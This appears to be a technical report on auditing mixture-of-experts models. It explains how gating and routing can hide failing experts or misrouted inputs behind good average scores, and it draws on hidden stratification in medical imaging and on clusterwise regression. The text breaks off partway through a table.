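# Auditing mixture-of-experts models: whether every expert must be tested, and how routing can hide failures

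## What a routed model is and what an audit of it must establish

A mixture-of-experts model is a machine-learning model that divides its work among several sub-models, called experts. A component called the gate uses each input to determine which experts will process it, or how much weight each expert's output will carry. The design dates from around 1991, and most of the large language models whose designs are public now use some form of it. The design makes testing harder because a test input exercises only the experts that the gate picks for it. A long run of good results may therefore be no evidence about an expert that the gate seldom picks. This report uses "routed model" for any system where a gate decides which sub-models process each input, whatever its makers call it, because the same difficulty arises in all of them.

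### Gate, expert and gate region

Suppose a program predicts a building's electricity use for a day from the outdoor temperature. Use falls as cold weather turns mild, stays flat across mild temperatures, and rises once the air conditioning starts. One straight line fits this pattern badly, so an engineer fits separate lines to cold, mild and hot days. Each line is an expert, and the rule that picks a line is the gate. The gate picks the cold-weather line below 12 °C, the mild-weather line from 12 to 22 °C, and the hot-weather line above 22 °C. The range from 12 to 22 °C is the mild-weather expert's gate region, the set of inputs that the gate sends to it.

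The hot-weather line may be a bad fit. But the predictor can also go wrong when all three lines are good, if the gate puts its upper boundary at 26 °C. It then sends 24 °C days to the mild-weather line, which does not account for air conditioning. This is misrouting, in which the gate sends an input to an expert that handles it worse than another available expert would. An engineer who checks each line only against days from its own season will not detect this error.

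In most routed models nobody writes the boundaries by hand. Training finds the gate and the experts together, by a method that goes back to Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. Earlier systems had blended the experts' outputs and trained on the error of the blend. Each expert then had to cancel whatever error the others left over, and many experts ended up working on every case. The 1991 method makes the experts compete instead. For each training example it computes a share of responsibility for expert $i$:

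$$h_i = \frac{g_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert d - o_i\rVert^2}}{\sum_j g_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert d - o_j\rVert^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the desired output, $o_i$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is the weight that the gate gave it. An expert gets a larger share $h_i$ if its output was closer to $d$ than those of the other experts. Training then moves $g_i$ towards $h_i$ and corrects expert $i$ in proportion to $h_i$. A small early advantage on some kind of input therefore grows, because the better expert gets more of those inputs and improves on them, while the others shift towards different inputs. Jacobs (2008) adds in a teaching handout, *Mixtures-of-Experts*, that typically only one expert has a large share for each training example, so only that expert learns from it.

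Experts can fail separately because each has its own parameters and has learned almost entirely from its own region of the input space.

The regions also need not match any category a person would name. Jacobs and colleagues tried the method on four vowels spoken by 75 people, with two sound frequencies as the input and experts so simple that each could draw only one straight dividing line. In one run, the boundary between two similar vowels followed one expert's line on one side of the gate's own dividing line and another expert's line on the other side. Whether the system correctly classified a sound near where the boundary crossed the gate's line depended on both experts and the gate together. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three experts ended with a weight of practically zero on every case, so a model can use far fewer experts than its specification lists.

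The gate and the experts may receive different inputs. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan trained six experts to control a simulated robot arm carrying various loads. The experts received the state of the arm and the desired acceleration, while the gate received only the identity of the load, not its mass. The gate still learned to send light, medium and heavy loads to different experts. In such a system, one mislabeled load could send a whole movement to the wrong expert, and testing the six experts would not reveal the error. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that the gate's input also strongly influenced how their system divided a vowel-recognition task among its experts.

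### Soft routing and Top-K routing

The systems of 1991 used soft routing, in which every expert contributes to every output. The gate computes a score $s_i(x)$ for each of the $n$ experts on input $x$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of what the experts $E_i$ produce:

$$y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j(x)}}$$

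Top-K routing runs only the $K$ experts with the highest scores. If $S(x)$ is the set of those experts, then

$$y(x) = \sum_{i \in S(x)} \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{j \in S(x)} e^{s_j(x)}}\,E_i(x)$$

The fraction renormalises the chosen experts' weights so that they sum to one. With $K = 1$, a single expert supplies the whole output. This is hard routing, and the electricity predictor with its fixed boundaries is an example.

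Suppose a learned gate replaces those boundaries, and on a 14 °C day it gives the mild-weather line a score of 2, the cold-weather line 1 and the hot-weather line 0. The lines predict 400, 500 and −100 kilowatt-hours. The last figure is absurd because the engineer fitted that line only to days much warmer than 14 °C. Soft routing gives the three lines weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and predicts 379. Top-2 routing drops the hot-weather line, renormalises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, and predicts 427. Hard routing predicts 400.

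ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) report in *Mixture-of-Experts* that models with and without renormalisation are both common. They explain that if the gate spreads its weight broadly over many experts, the chosen few may hold well under half of it. Without renormalisation, the output then shrinks merely because the rest of the weight went to experts that never ran. In the electricity example, Top-2 routing without renormalisation would predict 388 instead of 427.

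The choice of rule affects what a test can reveal. Under soft routing, every test exercises every expert, and a bad expert affects every output a little. Gate regions have no sharp edges, and Jacobs notes that a data point may lie in several at once. Under hard routing, a bad expert affects only the outputs in its own region, but at full strength, and tests from other regions cannot detect it. When $K$ is 2 or more, a gate region belongs to a set of experts. For example, inputs that go to the mild and cold lines form one region, and inputs that go to the mild and hot lines form another.

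### Three kinds of system

The electricity predictor is the simplest kind of routed model, with one gate over a few separately fitted predictors. The gate makes one decision per input. An auditor with access to the parts can bypass the gate, feed any input to any expert, and compare the answers to tell a bad expert from a bad routing decision.

A sparse language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Many or all of these layers have their own gate and experts, and each token is routed separately at each of them. Two tokens from one sentence can follow different paths, and so can the same word in two contexts. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces this design to Shazeer and colleagues, who applied Top-K routing to very large networks. Top-K routing was attractive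 because computation grows roughly with $K$, rather than with the number of experts as in soft routing. A developer can therefore add experts without greatly increasing the computation per token.

An expert in a routed model turns one list of numbers into another. That output isn't right or wrong by itself, so an auditor can judge an expert only by its effect on the whole model's output. ElKady and colleagues warn against thinking of "the code expert" or "the reasoning expert", since an expert's role emerges in training. They traced the routing in a 48-layer model that handles audio, video and text, using videos on 13 topics. Through the first 28 layers, each type of signal went to nearly the same experts whatever the topic (an average overlap of 0.97, where 1 means identical sets). The choice of experts began to depend on content only in the later layers. Sorting test questions by subject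 therefore doesn't sort them by gate region, at least in the early layers of that model.

Training affects where faults might lie. An expert learns only from the tokens the gate sends it, and Li notes that unpopular experts may go untrained for long stretches. Developers counter this by pushing tokens towards underused experts, but ElKady and colleagues say this sends some tokens to experts that are not their best match. Some misrouting is therefore expected. Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token, so every ordinary test exercises them.

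In the third kind of system, the sub-models are complete models. Software called a model router sends each whole request to one of them, for instance a cheap model for easy questions and an expensive one for hard questions. An auditor can query each model directly, as with the simple predictor, but each may itself be a sparse language model with thousands of gate decisions inside.

Among routed models, sparse language models now matter most in practice. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference collection updated to late November 2026, lists 93 models dated 2026. Of these, 71 are mixtures of experts, including every one with more than 33 billion parameters. Raschka chose the entries, so the proportion may not hold for all models from that year, but the pattern by size is clear. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a typical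 large model, with 816 billion parameters in total and 42 billion active. According to Raschka, its gates select 8 of 256 experts. Hard routing is also still in use, in a small reasoning model that Zyphra released in May 2026. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) names Google's Gemini as a commercial family that uses the mixture-of-experts design.

### Two aims that call for different tests

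An auditor may want to know how often the model fails in use. This requires defining what counts as an unacceptable output, then estimating the failure rate, which is the fraction of inputs that produce one. The natural way to estimate this rate, with a margin of error, is to test the model on inputs drawn at random from the traffic it receives, or from the best available imitation of that traffic. Gate regions that receive little traffic get few tests, which is appropriate because they contribute little to the overall failure rate.

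The auditor may instead want to find failures that matter even if they are rare, such as a dangerous dose recommended to one patient in ten thousand. Random traffic is poorly suited to this, so the tests should focus on cases where a failure is likely or would do serious harm. The result is a set of failing inputs, or a record of where the auditor looked and found nothing.

Targeted tests and random sampling cannot replace each other. If half the tests go to a suspect expert that handles one percent of traffic, the raw proportion of failures will not reflect what users experience, so the auditor must weight each region by its traffic before quoting a failure rate. A random sample with no failures is very weak evidence about a region that received only two or three of the sampled inputs.

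A safety audit must search for rare failures because the traffic a model receives can change. Lv and colleagues take the purpose of such an audit to be verifying whether a model produces or facilitates harmful behaviour in operation, and they include users who craft prompts to get past its safeguards. Someone who finds an input on which the model fails can send it as often as they like, so a failure that was rare in last month's traffic can become common.

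The word "audit" can also cover tools that measure what users ask, such as RouteScan. It counts the processor threads that each expert occupies while the model processes a prompt, and uses that pattern to score how likely the request is to be harmful, without reading the prompt or the answer. On types of harmful request absent from its training data, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 91 percent of the time. RouteScan could help an auditor decide which requests to examine, but it cannot supply a failure rate because it does not measure whether the model answered badly.

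### Five experts

Consider a model of the simplest kind, with one gate and five separately fitted experts, A to E, under hard routing. Every input goes to exactly one expert, and that expert's output is the model's output. The five gate regions therefore cover all inputs without overlapping. The traffic share of a region is the fraction of inputs that falls in it, and in use the shares are:

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E |
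|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic share | 50% | 30% | 15% | 4% | 1% |

The auditor can record which expert processed each input and judge whether the output was acceptable. Each expert has its own failure rate within its region, and the auditor does not know any of the five rates in advance.

An auditor could reasonably skip testing E. Even if E failed on every input, it would add only one percentage point to the overall failure rate, and the money might do more good spent on A. But that one percent may contain the inputs on which mistakes do the most harm, and if training traffic resembled traffic in use, E also had the fewest examples to learn from. Must the auditor test all five experts? And if all five pass on the inputs each was meant to handle, is that enough, given that the gate determines which inputs they actually get?

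## How an average score hides a failing expert

A model with five experts can have a good overall score even if one of them fails often, because the overall failure rate is an average weighted by the traffic each expert receives. A good overall score therefore doesn't remove the need to test the experts one by one.

### The overall rate as a weighted sum

Write $w_i$ for the traffic share of gate region $i$ and $f_i$ for the failure rate inside it. Each input falls in exactly one region, so a fraction $w_i f_i$ of all inputs both falls in region $i$ and fails. Adding up the regions gives the overall failure rate $F$:

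$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

The identity holds exactly for any division of the inputs into non-overlapping groups. Under Top-2 routing, inputs must be grouped by the pair of experts that processes them, because summing over single experts would count each failure twice.

Suppose the model with experts A to E must fail on no more than 0.5 percent of inputs. Experts A to D each fail on 0.1 percent of theirs, and E, with its one percent of traffic, fails on 20 percent:

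$$F = 0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.00299$$

The model fails on about 0.3 percent of inputs and passes, even though two thirds of its failures come from the one percent of inputs routed to expert E. The model would still pass if E failed on 40 percent of the inputs it receives.

Now suppose the users change. E's share rises from 1 to 10 percent, and the other four shares shrink in proportion:

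$$F = 0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.0209$$

The model now fails on about 2.1 percent of inputs, seven times as many as before and four times the limit, even though no expert has changed. The failure rate exceeds the limit once E's share passes about 2.01 percent, slightly more than double its very small original share.

This calculation assumes that E receives more of the same kinds of input. If the new inputs differ from the old ones, $f_E$ will change too, because the 20 percent is an average over the inputs that reach E. A high failure rate in E's region also does not prove that the expert is at fault, since misrouting could cause it.

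### Experts that few tests reach

Gates in real models can give experts very small shares of the work. In *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) counted how often each expert ran in large language models. In one layer of DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per layer, the busiest 30 percent did about 70 percent of the work on a set of ChatGPT prompts. The other 179 or so experts did the rest, averaging about 0.17 percent each.

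Rarely used experts can still matter. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a similar long tail in a smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where many experts ran less than 2 percent of the time on mathematics problems. Removing the least active quarter of the experts cut performance on mathematics tests by more than 10 percent, but a fault in just one of them would probably change the score far less.

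A seldom-used expert may also be easier to damage. Developers often compress a finished model by storing its parameters at lower precision, which is called quantization. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) analyses a simple classifier with hard routing and two experts, one for a rare kind of request (less than a quarter of traffic) and one for the common kind. On the rare requests, the right answer leads the wrong one by a smaller margin, so small errors from quantization can more easily change the result. The paper assumes this smaller margin, based on earlier research, but the example shows how an expert with little weight in the average can also be more likely to fail.

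Quantization can also harm rare experts through the choice of sample texts, which developers run through the model to decide how to round its parameters. According to *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, these texts typically activate only some of the experts. The rest end up with larger rounding errors, and the compressed model can then lose accuracy unpredictably in use. The model's developers responded by using prompts from many domains, which activated nearly all the experts. *RTAQ* (2026) describes a compression method that cannot estimate the harm from rounding an expert's parameters if no sample token reaches that expert, so it would choose the expert's precision without evidence. To prevent this, the method picks 128 of 1,024 documents by how well they cover the experts, giving extra weight to experts that few documents have reached so far.

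A test set can have the same gap. If it contains no inputs from E's region, E's term drops out of the sum, and the test score is the same whether E is perfect or fails every time. This can happen by chance, since a random sample of 100 inputs will miss E more than a third of the time. It can also happen systematically if a developer draws the sample texts and the test set from the same sources, because the experts that compression damaged most will then tend to be the ones the tests seldom reach.

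An aggregate measure may miss changes in individual experts. In an experiment in *QuantaSpike* (2026), a more varied set of sample texts reached many more experts, but the compressed model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, did not change. The additional experts may already have been fine, or the evaluation text may have given them too little weight for an improvement to show. This small diagnostic experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

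An auditor who can log which experts run can at least count the tests in each region and find any region that has none. A later section calculates how many tests each region needs.

### A test set with the wrong mix

A test set may reach every expert and still mislead if it reaches them in the wrong proportions. Let $v_i$ be the share of region $i$ in the test set. The test then estimates $\sum v_i f_i$, and its error as an estimate of the failure rate in use is

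$$F_{\text{use}} - F_{\text{test}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - v_i)\, f_i$$

A test set understates the failure rate if it has too few inputs from the regions where the model fails most. If an auditor keeps last year's test set after E's share of traffic has grown to 10 percent, the measured failure rate is still 0.3 percent, while the rate in use is 2.1 percent. A test set with ten times E's true share would overstate the failure rate, and a model that stays within the limit in use would fail the audit.

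Public benchmarks can use a very different mix of experts from everyday use. Xu and colleagues compared the ten busiest experts in each layer on prompts from a mathematics competition and on prompts from ChatGPT users. On average, about 13 percent of those experts were the same. For four other datasets, the overlap with the ChatGPT prompts ranged from 17 to 67 percent. Experts outside the top ten also ran, so a mathematics benchmark still tests a chat user's experts to some extent, but it concentrates on different ones.

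*ELDR* (2026) found a similar pattern in three language models. Requests about code, mathematics, medicine and law each relied more heavily on different experts, as did requests in different languages. Those comparisons come from the layer in each model where the contrast was sharpest, and ElKady and colleagues found almost no effect of topic in their model's early layers. Still, when a company launches its product in a new country, some experts' shares of traffic will probably change. Safety training can also shift the shares by changing which experts the gate picks.

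If the auditor has a reliable failure rate for each region, they can calculate the overall failure rate for a new traffic mix without retesting, as long as each region still receives the same kinds of input. They use the old rates and the new shares in the identity.

### Good and bad cases in one gate region

The failure rate for an expert's gate region is also an average, so it can hide frequent failures on a rare kind of input. Suppose one in 200 of the inputs that reach expert A gives a quantity in an unusual unit, and A gets a fifth of those wrong and everything else right. Its failure rate is 0.1 percent, so it will look good in a table of scores by expert. That rate is the average of A's failure rates on each kind of input, weighted by how often each kind occurs, just as the model's overall failure rate is a weighted average across gate regions.

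Medical imaging has the best-documented cases. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied ordinary neural networks with no gate or experts. "Hidden stratification" means that a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets of cases. "Lung cancer", for instance, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. Across three collections of X-rays, they found that performance differed by up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets.

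They looked for these subsets in three ways. In the first, schema completion, a human expert lists the subsets in advance and labels the test cases accordingly. A radiologist did this for a network that detects hip fractures. The network caught 98.1 percent of all fractures in the test set, but only 91.1 percent of those in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0 percent of the subtle ones. The 81 neck fractures made up 13 percent of the cases, but by these figures they account for about 7 of the roughly 12 fractures the network missed. Schema completion takes a lot of work and cannot reveal a subset that the expert did not think of.

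The same method showed a different pattern in MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC, which is the probability that a network ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Degenerative disease was the most common of the labelled subsets, at 43 percent of abnormal cases, so a failing subset need not be rare. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point to subtle visual signs and poor labels, since only 60 percent of these cases were originally labelled abnormal.

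In error auditing, a person reads through the model's mistakes and looks for a pattern. A radiologist audited a network trained on CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80 percent of the positive test cases had one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk. Error auditing doesn't require a list of subsets in advance, but someone has to spot the pattern, which is hard if a dangerous subset contributes only a few errors.

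In algorithmic measurement, a program searches for the subsets where a model performs poorly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the test images of each class by the network's internal features and compared a group that had many errors with one that had few. This worked well on the collapsed-lung images, where 17 percent of the high-error group had drains, compared with 84 percent of the low-error group. On MURA, the two groups contained nearly the same proportions of hardware and of degenerative disease, so the grouping did not recover subsets that the radiologist had already shown to matter.

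### Finding failing subsets without labels

Later work has focused on automatic search, because hospitals often lack the records that schema completion requires. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts, and sorted 22,281 test X-rays into 15 groups using the network's predictions and image features from a separate, general-purpose model. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray. In one group, mostly men with a high body mass index, the network detected only 10 percent of the enlarged hearts.

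The method itself accounts for part of the wider range. The group with the lowest accuracy contains images the network nearly always called positive. Any such group will show few missed cases and many false alarms, whatever else its images have in common. Its accuracy will be close to the proportion of its images that are actually positive, here about 61 percent. The group does not identify a type of patient, but it is still a useful warning that positive predictions of this kind are unreliable.

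Real data pose a harder problem because nobody knows their true subsets. Bissoto and colleagues therefore also added two artificial marks to X-rays, and their method correctly separated all four combinations of the marks. On the real images, the recorded facts could not explain some of the groups, and the associations that did appear do not establish causes. The groups also depended on the image model used. When the researchers replaced the general-purpose model with a biomedical one, the performance gaps stayed about the same size, but 4 of the 15 groups were linked to lung disease, compared with none before.

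Other methods make different choices about what should count as similar:

- *AIA²* (2026) combines the content of a text with the model's prediction for it. Grouping by content alone ignores how the model behaves, while grouping by predictions alone lumps unrelated inputs together.
- Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, ignore the network altogether and group X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contain. Training teaches a network to disregard irrelevant variation in images, they argue, so its internal features may omit the very irregularities that cause failures. Performance varied more across their groups than across random groups with the same sizes and label proportions, sometimes nearly twice as much.
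- Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, group errors by the intermediate concepts that the model got wrong, such as "dark skin" in a classifier of skin lesions. This gives a readable account of each failure, but it works only for models that predict such concepts first. They also warn that some groups are mere noise and that reviewing every group is often impractical, so they rank the groups by how consistent the errors are.
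- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, estimate missing facts such as age or image quality from the image itself, and correct the estimates with a small labelled set. The gap in performance was widest between age groups for photographs of the retina, and between parts of the body for skin lesions. They conclude that no single list of subgroups will serve for every task.

An auditor can use these methods to find subsets where the model may fail, but someone who knows the subject then needs to check them with fresh test cases. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no failing subset exists, as the MURA result showed.

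### The gate's partition is one cut among many

A gate also sorts inputs into groups without any labels from the auditor. These groups are convenient to check, and they are the right ones for finding a faulty expert. But they may not isolate the failures that remain after training, because training shapes the gate to make the whole model's outputs good and doesn't require it to group those failures together.

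Studies of language models disagree about how coherent the regions are. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, took the 20 internal features that best predicted when each expert would run and sorted them by meaning. In gpt-oss-20b, each expert's features covered about 11 topics on average, compared with one for a single-subject expert and about 17 for random assignment. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what experts contribute to a layer's output instead of what triggers them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found experts for fields as narrow as Java programming or geometry, with some overlap between neighbouring fields.

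The two studies examined different models and measured different things, so both may be right. For an auditor, an average score can hide failures in either kind of expert, though to different degrees. If an expert serves eleven unrelated topics, its score is an average over all eleven. A geometry expert handles more similar problems, but it may still fail on one type of geometry problem and solve the rest.

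*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) shows that tokens with similar internal representations must go to similar experts, because the gate in these models is a simple linear function of that representation. If the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong have similar representations at the gate, they will go to the same experts. Wang and colleagues also found that inputs on unrelated subjects could activate nearly identical experts in the deeper layers.

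A failure can also be spread across regions. Suppose B, C and D mishandle unusual units just as A does. In each region, one input in 200 contains such a unit, and the expert gets a fifth of those wrong. These errors would account for each expert's entire 0.1 percent failure rate. Inputs with unusual units would fail as often as inputs to E, yet a table of scores by expert would show one bad expert and four good ones. Grouping the same test results by unit would expose the problem.

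## Checking the partition: what clusterwise regression teaches

An auditor who scores each expert in its own gate region also needs to know whether the gate divides the inputs well. Statisticians have studied a simpler form of this problem since 1979. In clusterwise regression, an analyst divides data into groups and fits a separate regression to each, choosing the groups so that the regressions fit well. Each regression corresponds to an expert, but the basic method has no gate. It groups only cases whose outcomes are already known, so the analyst must add a gate before predicting new ones. Because the gate is separate, researchers can measure how much error it adds to the experts' own.

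### Fitting the groups and the regressions together

Suppose there are $n$ cases, each with inputs $x_j$ and a known outcome $y_j$. The analyst looks for $k$ groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$, and a slope vector $w_i$ and intercept $b_i$ for each group, that minimise the total squared error:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j \in C_i} \left(y_j - x_j^{\top} w_i - b_i\right)^2$$

Every case must belong to exactly one group. Gitman, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Novel Prediction Techniques Based on Clusterwise Linear Regression*, note that this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer. The usual approximate method alternates between two simple tasks:

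1. Assign every case to a group at random.
2. Fit a regression to each group by least squares.
3. Move each case to the group whose regression comes closest to its outcome.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no case moves.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the total error, so the procedure eventually stops.

Researchers usually credit this method to Helmuth Späth, who published the first algorithm for the problem in 1979. His own program, in the version by Spaeth and Burkardt, works slightly differently. It takes one case at a time, refits the regression the case would leave and the one it would join, and moves the case only if the total error falls. It also sets a minimum group size, which must be at least the number of input variables. Without a minimum, a group could shrink until its regression had as many coefficients as cases and fitted them all perfectly.

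In 1988 DeSarbo and Cron replaced the all-or-nothing groups with probabilities. Their version treats each outcome as a draw from a mixture of $k$ regressions with normally distributed errors:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(y;\; x^{\top} w_i + b_i,\; \sigma_i^2\right)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the proportion of cases that come from regression $i$, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its errors. The fitting procedure computes the probability that each case came from each regression, refits every regression with those probabilities as weights, and repeats. These probabilities have the same form as the shares of responsibility $h_i$ in the 1991 method for training experts.

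This mixture still has no gate, because $\pi_i$ is the same for every input. Gitman and colleagues show that using these proportions to average the regressions' predictions gives $x^{\top}\sum_i \pi_i w_i + \sum_i \pi_i b_i$, a single linear function, however many groups the model has. To get a gate, the analyst has to let the weights depend on $x$. Vilsmeier, Eibensteiner and colleagues (2026) describe mixtures of this kind in *Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies*, a review of 55 publications. A common choice for the weights is multinomial logistic regression, which is the softmax formula of soft routing with scores linear in the inputs.

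### Different starts, different groups

The alternating procedure can stop at a local optimum, a solution that its own steps cannot improve even though a better one exists. Take six cases with outcomes 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and let each "regression" be a constant, the mean of its group. The best three groups are the three neighbouring pairs, with a total squared error of 1.5. Suppose the random start instead puts 0 in one group, 1 in another and the other four cases in the third. The means are then 0, 1 and 15.5. Every case is already closest to the mean of its own group, so the procedure stops at once with a total squared error of 101.

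Analysts usually respond by running the procedure from many random starts and keeping the best result, as *Blocked Clusterwise Regression* (Cytrynbaum, 2020) does. *Variable Neighborhood Search for Least Squares Clusterwise Regression* (Caporossi and Hansen, 2005) tested how well restarts work on 5,000 cases generated from ten regressions without noise, so a perfect fit existed. Two search methods that kept modifying the best solution found so far reached the perfect fit every time. Random restarts, given the same five minutes of computing time, left an average total error of 831. On a real set of 506 housing records, the three methods performed almost equally with two groups. With ten groups, restarts left an average error of 71, compared with 38 for the better of the other two methods.

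Kuang and Ooi (2025), in *Incremental Seeded EM Algorithm for Clusterwise Linear Regression*, found that in most of the local optima they encountered, one regression had attracted all the cases that belonged to another, leaving the second group empty. Similarly, most experts in the early vowel experiments ended with almost no weight. Kuang and Ooi also found that restarts help less as the number of groups and inputs grows, and that ordinary methods can do badly with as few as three groups and ten inputs.

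Different starts can also produce very different groups. Gitman and colleagues saw this often, so they averaged the predictions of ten runs. On the housing data, averaging cut the mean squared error of their best kind of model from 13.5 to 9.3.

Test results for one trained model may therefore not carry over to a retrained copy. Even if two runs produce the same groups, the experts are numbered arbitrarily, so expert 3 in one run may be expert 1 in the other. After any retraining, an auditor has to record the new gate regions before comparing scores by expert.

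### A good fit to outcomes that nothing predicts

A more serious problem is that the groups can fit very well even when the inputs carry no information. Suppose the outcomes are random draws from a standard normal distribution, unrelated to any input. Put the positive outcomes in one group and the negative ones in the other, and fit a constant to each. The mean of the positive half is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, and the mean of the negative half is $-0.80$. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the outcomes that a model accounts for. The total variance is 1, and the two group means account for

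$$R^2 = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64$$

With the cuts in the best places, $R^2$ rises to about 0.81 for three groups, 0.88 for four and 0.97 for eight. Despite this close fit, the model cannot predict a new case, because assigning the case to a group requires knowing its outcome.

Brusco and colleagues warned about this in 2008. As Kuang and Ooi recount the argument, the grouping and the regressions both reduce the error, and the objective combines the two reductions, so we can't tell from a low total error which of them produced it. With too many groups, most of the reduction comes from the grouping, and the regressions inside the groups offer no useful insight into the data.

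A partition can easily have too many groups. Cytrynbaum gives the example of 200 firms whose output depends on labour, capital, materials and electricity. If each input can have a low, medium or high effect, there are 81 possible combinations, and giving each its own group leaves fewer than three firms per regression on average.

Brusco and colleagues also proposed checking the model against one fitted to randomly generated outcomes, according to *Marketing Analytics* (2018), a review of statistical methods in marketing. A convenient way to generate these outcomes is to shuffle the real ones among the cases, which keeps their distribution but breaks any link with the inputs. The analyst then refits the whole model with the same number of groups and random starts, and repeats the shuffle and refit perhaps a hundred times. If the real data give an $R^2$ of 0.66 and the shuffled data typically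 give 0.64, nearly all of the fit comes from the grouping.

A two-group model may pass this check merely because one line fits the real data fairly well, since shuffling also destroys any relationship that a single regression would have captured. To test the groups themselves, the analyst can fit one plain regression, shuffle its errors among the cases, add them back to its predictions, and refit the grouped model to these artificial outcomes. If the grouped model fits the real data no better than it fits the artificial outcomes, there is no sign that the groups add anything to the plain regression.

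Neither version of the check tells the analyst whether a new case can be matched to the right group.

### Why a new case is hard to place

Suppose an energy company has records of outdoor temperature and daily electricity use from two buildings, but the records aren't labeled by building. At 0 °C, the building with electric heating uses 900 kilowatt-hours a day and the one with gas heating uses 300. Clusterwise regression can separate the past records easily, since a cold day with high use must come from the building with electric heating. But if someone asks for a prediction and gives only the temperature, 0 °C, nothing in the input shows which regression to use, even though both are accurate.

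Kuang and Ooi call a data set X-predictable if the inputs alone are enough to identify the group with high confidence. They measure this for any input with

$$XP = 1 + \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the input belongs to group $k$, and $K$ is the number of groups. The value is 1 when the group is certain and 0 when all groups are equally likely. With two groups, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.92, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.53. If the two buildings are equally common in the data, the 0 °C request scores 0. An auditor could compute the same measure from a gate's weights to find inputs near its boundaries, which a later section covers, although a gate can be confident and wrong.

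When the group is uncertain, a model can pick one regression or average them all. Picking one of the two buildings at random gives an error of zero half the time and 600 kilowatt-hours the other half, so the mean squared error is 180,000. Averaging predicts 600 kilowatt-hours, which is always wrong by 300, so its mean squared error is only 90,000. Kuang and Ooi report that averaging almost always does better by this kind of measure, but they warn that the average may match none of the groups and could mislead someone who has to make a decision with it. Here, neither building ever uses 600 kilowatt-hours at 0 °C. If an acceptable prediction has to be within 100 kilowatt-hours, averaging fails every time despite its lower squared error, while picking at random fails half the time.

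An analyst can avoid the difficulty by forming the groups from the inputs alone and fitting the regressions afterwards, which makes a new case easy to place. Vilsmeier and colleagues call such groups "agnostic", and groups that the outcome helped to form "informed". They point out that agnostic groups make outcomes more uniform within each group only if the natural clusters in the inputs also differ in their outcomes. Agnostic groups would not help in the electricity example, because both buildings have the same weather.

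The 1991 method trains experts on groups formed using the desired output, because each expert's share of responsibility for an example depends on that output. In use, the desired output is unknown, so the gate must predict from the input which expert would do best.

### A gate that is right 87 percent of the time

Gitman and colleagues measured how much a gate's wrong guesses worsened predictions. They wanted to predict how long each patient stayed in hospital, using about 400,000 hospital insurance claims from 2014 with 146 input variables. They formed the groups on all the claims so that they would know the correct group for every test claim, then used three quarters for training and the rest for testing. The gate was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and it had to predict each test claim's group from the inputs alone.

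They also tried adding a penalty that pushes the groups apart in the space of inputs. A strong penalty makes the groups easier to tell apart but lets the regressions fit less well. One plain regression on all the claims had an $R^2$ of 0.30. The grouped models compared with it as follows:

| Groups | Separation penalty | $R^2$ with true group known | Gate picks correct group | $R^2$ using the gate's pick | $R^2$ weighting all experts |
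|---|---|---|---|---|---|
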